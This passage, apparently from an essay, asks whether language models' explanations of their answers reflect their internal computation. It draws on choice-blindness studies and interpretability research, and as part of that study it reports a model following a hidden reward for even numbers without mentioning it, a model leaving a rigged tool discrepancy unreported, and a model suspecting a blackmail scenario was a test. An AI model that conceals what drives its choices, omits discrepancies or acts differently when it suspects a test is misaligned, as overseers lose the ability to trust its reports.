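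People in earlier experiments later preferred the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. An observer who believed their explanations might therefore have predicted their later choices better. But what they said about the swapped face could not have been their reason for choosing it, because they had chosen the other one. A false explanation of what someone has just done can therefore still help predict what they do next.

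Wu also tested fifteen language models by calmly telling them that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. The models had an advantage over the people because they could still see their earlier answers. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false claims when it could see its earlier choice and reasoning, but 51.7% when it could see only the choice. Six models still rejected nearly all the false claims without their reasoning, so some were better than others at using the record of their choice alone.

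*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which random sampling selected one of a model's possible choices. Once that choice was part of the conversation, the model's later preference matched it about 99% of the time, and the model produced explanations to fit it, even though the choice had been partly a matter of chance. When the experimenters had already put both a choice and a reason in the text, the model gave that reason.

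### Do models know themselves better than outsiders do?

A model has privileged access to itself if it can use information about its own internal state that an outside observer can't get. Mayne and colleagues take the small advantage of models' own explanations as evidence of privileged access. Some of the advantage could come from the private reasoning that many models write before answering. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, still had an advantage of 1.7 percentage points.

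The result may have a simpler explanation. A model that weighs length of service heavily when it answers will probably also weigh it heavily when it explains the answer, because the same network does both. Its explanation could then be a fresh judgement about the employee rather than a report on how it made the earlier one. Someone who reasons much as another person does can often predict her without access to her mind, as in Heal's example of the friend and the sum. Models from other developers may explain GPT-5.2's answers less well only because they weigh the evidence differently.

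Karvonen and colleagues used a test that deals with part of this problem. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether changing a prompt would change Qwen's behaviour, and gave both the same examples of what Qwen had done. If Qwen had privileged access, it should have predicted itself better than Llama did. It did not, and Llama had no advantage in predicting itself either when the other model had enough evidence about its behaviour.

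That does not rule out privileged access in all models. Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage for the same two models in experiments with planted hints, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their own result differed. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model needs more training examples before the effect appears on varied questions. Larger models might also have abilities that these two lack.

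People often explain themselves better than strangers can, partly because they know more about their own past. The colleague who leaves at 5:10 may remember looking up the 5:20 bus, but someone who had watched him do it would have the same evidence. Nisbett and Wilson's findings are compatible with this advantage. They count against the stronger assumption that a person who sincerely explains a choice has observed what caused it. That assumption is even less justified when a language model explains itself fluently, because it learned to write from people who explain themselves in the same way.

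## Predicting outputs and knowing the internal computation

The best predictor of a language model's output is an exact copy of the model. A program usually chooses each token using a random-number generator. If two people run the same network on the same text, with the same software, hardware and starting number for the generator (its "seed"), they will get the same answer word for word. Someone can therefore predict how a model will answer a customer's question tomorrow by running the question through a copy today.

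Like an atom-by-atom simulation of a colleague, the copy also predicts correctly when someone changes the situation, but its user learns only what the answer will be. If the copy refuses a request, the user knows that the original will refuse too, but not whether the topic, the wording or an earlier remark caused the refusal. If the model has reasons, the copy has the same ones, but the user may not know any of them.

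The user could find out more by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the copy. A copy is excellent for such experiments, but the explanation would come from the pattern in the results, which the user could also have found by experimenting on the original.

### Good predictions from wrong ideas

People can also predict a system well while being wrong about how it works. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts from Twitter/X. One of 25 algorithms had ranked the posts, and the participants had to work out how. After practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

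Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm's outputs well only if the algorithm used a concept that comes easily to mind, the concept was a single idea rather than a mix of several, and the algorithm applied it much as people do. Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time for the other twenty.

Some of the algorithms people could predict were complex. Two used GPT-4o, a large language model, to rate how well written a post was or how factual it seemed. But people did little better than chance at predicting a simple algorithm that only measured commas as a share of a post's punctuation, because hardly anyone thinks to consider commas.

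The participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked. Only 133 of them (11%) gave a description that was completely or largely correct, and 125 of these had one of the five predictable algorithms. Those who gave a completely correct description predicted 97.5% of the rankings, and those who gave a completely wrong one predicted 55%.

However, about 8% of participants predicted correctly at least 80% of the time with a description that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm. One woman put the post with fewer words first and scored 87%, although her algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns did almost perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old. These participants had found correlations that happened to hold in this collection of posts. If the researchers had given an old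 post more pronouns, the age rule would probably have failed.

Even a correct description in this study covered only what the algorithm ranked posts by. Someone who knows that a feed puts well-written posts first can explain the order of the posts, but not how GPT-4o decides that a post is well written. Popowski and colleagues point out that people can use a refrigerator's controls without understanding how it cools, but that they often need to know about a system's internal workings to detect its errors.

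### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anyone who can add can predict a competent language model's answer to 36 + 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, computes the answer. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs.

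When a network processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret one by one because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate much of Claude's internal activity using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them, then drew a graph of how the features affected one another and the answer.

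For 36 + 59, the graph contained two paths:

```
Rough size:  about 36 plus about 60         → sum is near 92
Last digit:  ends in 6 plus ends in 9       → sum ends in 5
Combined:    near 92 and ends in 5          → 95
```

Like many people, the model has memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But it estimates the size of the whole sum separately and combines the two results, rather than carrying anything into the tens column.

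When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught at school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They also traced the computation in that conversation and found the same features as before. They explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, but learned to add through automatic adjustments to its parameters.

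Claude's account is a good justification for answering 95. It would also do well on a test of simulatability, although the model's mistakes might show that the account is false. A pupil who forgets to carry will answer 85 to 36 + 59 but will get 36 + 51 right, because it requires no carrying. A model that combined a last digit of 7 with a bad estimate of 93 would get 36 + 51 wrong, answering 97. But an outside observer gets little evidence of this kind from a model that rarely makes mistakes.

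Knowing the internal computation also reveals connections between outputs that an observer would probably not group together. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in texts that contained no visible sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. Another was a list of references, where it predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* had appeared in 1995, apparently by adding 36 to the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

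Other work describes similar computations differently. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) also reports a division of labour, with some components mainly estimating the size of the answer and others mainly working out properties such as whether it is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, much like turning the hands of a clock. These accounts may be compatible, since a point's height on a helix could indicate the size of a number and its angle the last digit, or different models may add in different ways. Looking inside a model rules out some explanations, but more than one may still fit.

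### Changing a step inside the model

The graphs describe the second network, which imitates Claude imperfectly, so Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis. To test it, they change the activity of particular features in Claude itself. One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that Claude first identifies the state as Texas and then finds the capital of Texas. The researchers tried several changes:

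| Change inside the model | What the model then answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the features for Dallas | Other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for saying a capital | Something other than a capital |
| Replace the features for Texas with those for California | Sacramento |

These are interventions in Woodward's sense, but they change a step between the question and the answer. Someone could predict their results by making the same change to an exact copy. The graph also lets a person who understands it work out beforehand that California should lead to Sacramento.

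The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful examples, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. Their way of intervening also forces some of the internal effects to agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answers, which the graph could predict wrongly.

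The Dallas example also contains a shortcut that runs alongside the two-step reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that models differ from human thinkers in how they use many mechanisms in parallel. A model may recall a memorised phrase, apply a rule of thumb and use a general principle to produce a single answer. Beckmann and Queloz think some of these mechanisms deserve to be called understanding, while others are closer to Block's look-up machine. They recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a given task, rather than whether language models understand in general.

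Parallel mechanisms make it hard to identify a single reason for an answer. If the two-step route and the shortcut both favour Austin, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, much as Davidson's poisoner might have acted on either motive alone. Researchers can estimate how much each route contributes, which nobody can do for the poisoner's motives. If both routes contributed, "it answered Austin because Dallas is in Texas" is only part of the explanation.

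### Scoring internal explanations by prediction

A label such as "Texas" could be wrong, so researchers often check whether it helps someone predict when the feature will be active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system in which language models write explanations of features, and several ways of scoring those explanations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe individual neurons and test the descriptions partly by using them to predict how the neurons fire.

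The question of whether prediction is enough therefore also applies to the model's internal parts. Tigges and colleagues discuss a neuron that is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second use connected with tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado could predict the neuron's activity in nearly every text. It would fail only in the rare tornado cases, like an observer who predicts when a colleague will leave the office on every day except during a bus strike.

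Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) set a stricter standard for an explanation as a whole, which they call explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the model's activity at each intermediate step and not just its outputs. The school method of addition gives the right sums but fails this test. An exact copy of the model passes perfectly because it reproduces every step, so an explanation must be one that a person can follow as well as being faithful.

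A more recent method tries to write such accounts in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy to turn an activation into a short text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text alone. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes, so the company counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The score is:

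```
score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction)
            / (average squared error of always guessing the average activation)
```

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a score of 0 means the text is no more useful than guessing the average. After training on summaries of the text that the model was reading, the copies score about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

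A high score could be misleading if the two copies had developed a private code in which words did not have their ordinary meanings. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meanings of the words.

The explanations nevertheless contain many false statements. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much to show whether any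 single claim was true. Claims about the model's thinking are much harder to check than claims about the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of these harder claims by editing them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet about someone who grabs a carrot. The explanation of its activations at the end of the first line suggested that it was already planning to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

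That edit might only have made the model more likely to write "mouse". In a more revealing second experiment, the researchers asked for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalised, and changed the model's activity to match, it chose odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit changed something that the choice seems to have depended on, without specifying which number to write.

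### Is a mechanism a reason?

The last-digit path is an explanatory reason because it explains why Claude's answer to 36 + 59 ends in 5, but it is harder to call it a motivating reason. Similarly, the signals in a colleague's nerves help to explain why he gets up to leave at 5:10, but nothing he thinks about his nerves motivates him to leave.

Some internal steps look more like considerations. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with pain below the ribs and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested problems with her vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active inside the model, although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder disorder.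 The model had also named preeclampsia when explaining its first answer.

The possibility of preeclampsia is a good reason to ask about the patient's vision, it affected the answer, and it appeared in the model's explanation. For someone who thinks reasons are causes with the right content, that is most of the evidence needed to call it the model's reason. They would still have to show that it caused the answer in the right way, which Davidson could not define even for people. Someone who thinks that only a being with purposes can act for reasons would first need to know whether the model has purposes.

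In another case, the explanatory reason differs from the possible motivating one. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced texts from the model's activity in one such conversation, and these repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was really Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

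The faulty examples explain the behaviour, but the model was not considering them when it answered. If it had a motivating reason, it was probably that the user spoke Russian. The model could have acted for that reason even if the user did not speak Russian, just as a colleague might leave to catch a bus that no longer runs.

Internal evidence can also help distinguish between motives for the same output. In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An observer might learn to predict this without knowing whether the model had planned to hide the tool's result or had relied on its own arithmetic. The texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a graph of its features supported this. References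 to deception appeared only where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that it had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

David Chalmers wants researchers to look for beliefs and goals of this kind directly. This project, which he calls propositional interpretability, aims to find out which propositions a system believes, wants to be true or considers likely. Ideally, researchers would keep a running log of these attitudes. Finding a concept is only a first step, because an active feature for Russian doesn't show whether the model believes that the user speaks Russian, doubts it or is only considering it.

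Beckmann and Queloz give an example of strong evidence that a model has a concept. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in an earlier Claude model that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The feature was strongly active only when the bridge was relevant. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model produced text claiming to be the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the model's output, and it may well represent the bridge. But it would be odd to explain that text by saying that the model had come to believe it was a bridge, unless it also began to reason and act accordingly.

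This is close to Friedman and Duede's argument that researchers need evidence of behaviour in many contexts before they attribute beliefs or desires. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to detect whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was in a test. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no mention of a test. But a text produced from its internal activity included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody could check directly whether the model had this suspicion, because there was no independent record of what it believed.

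The researchers instead varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken such a suspicion. For example, they compared tests with ordinary conversations and rewrote some tests to be more realistic. Mentions of suspicion in the texts rose and fell as expected, even in conversations where the model almost never expressed it. This is good evidence that the texts tracked something like a belief. Someone relying only on what the model said would have missed the suspicion, which counts in favour of Chalmers's view. Friedman and Duede could reply that the texts became credible only because the researchers compared them across many situations. They could also ask for evidence that the model *acts* differently when it has the suspicion.

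### How far the work has got

Anthropic's interpretability team originally hoped to understand a network's mechanisms completely, by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Complete understanding has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes as a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards solving particular problems.

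Another reason Lindsey gives for the change is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, someone who reads only the text will see fewer of the considerations that led to an answer.

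Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. In their tests, the new version more reliably found the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning. Texas would be such a result in the question about Dallas. A list of concepts is less informative than a sentence, but it leaves less room for invented details.

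Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of a well-known early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, without changing its size or training data. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in the largest language models, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could study a network directly, without training a second one that imitates it imperfectly. They would still have to find out which neurons produced a particular answer, and whether what those neurons did amounted to acting for a reason.
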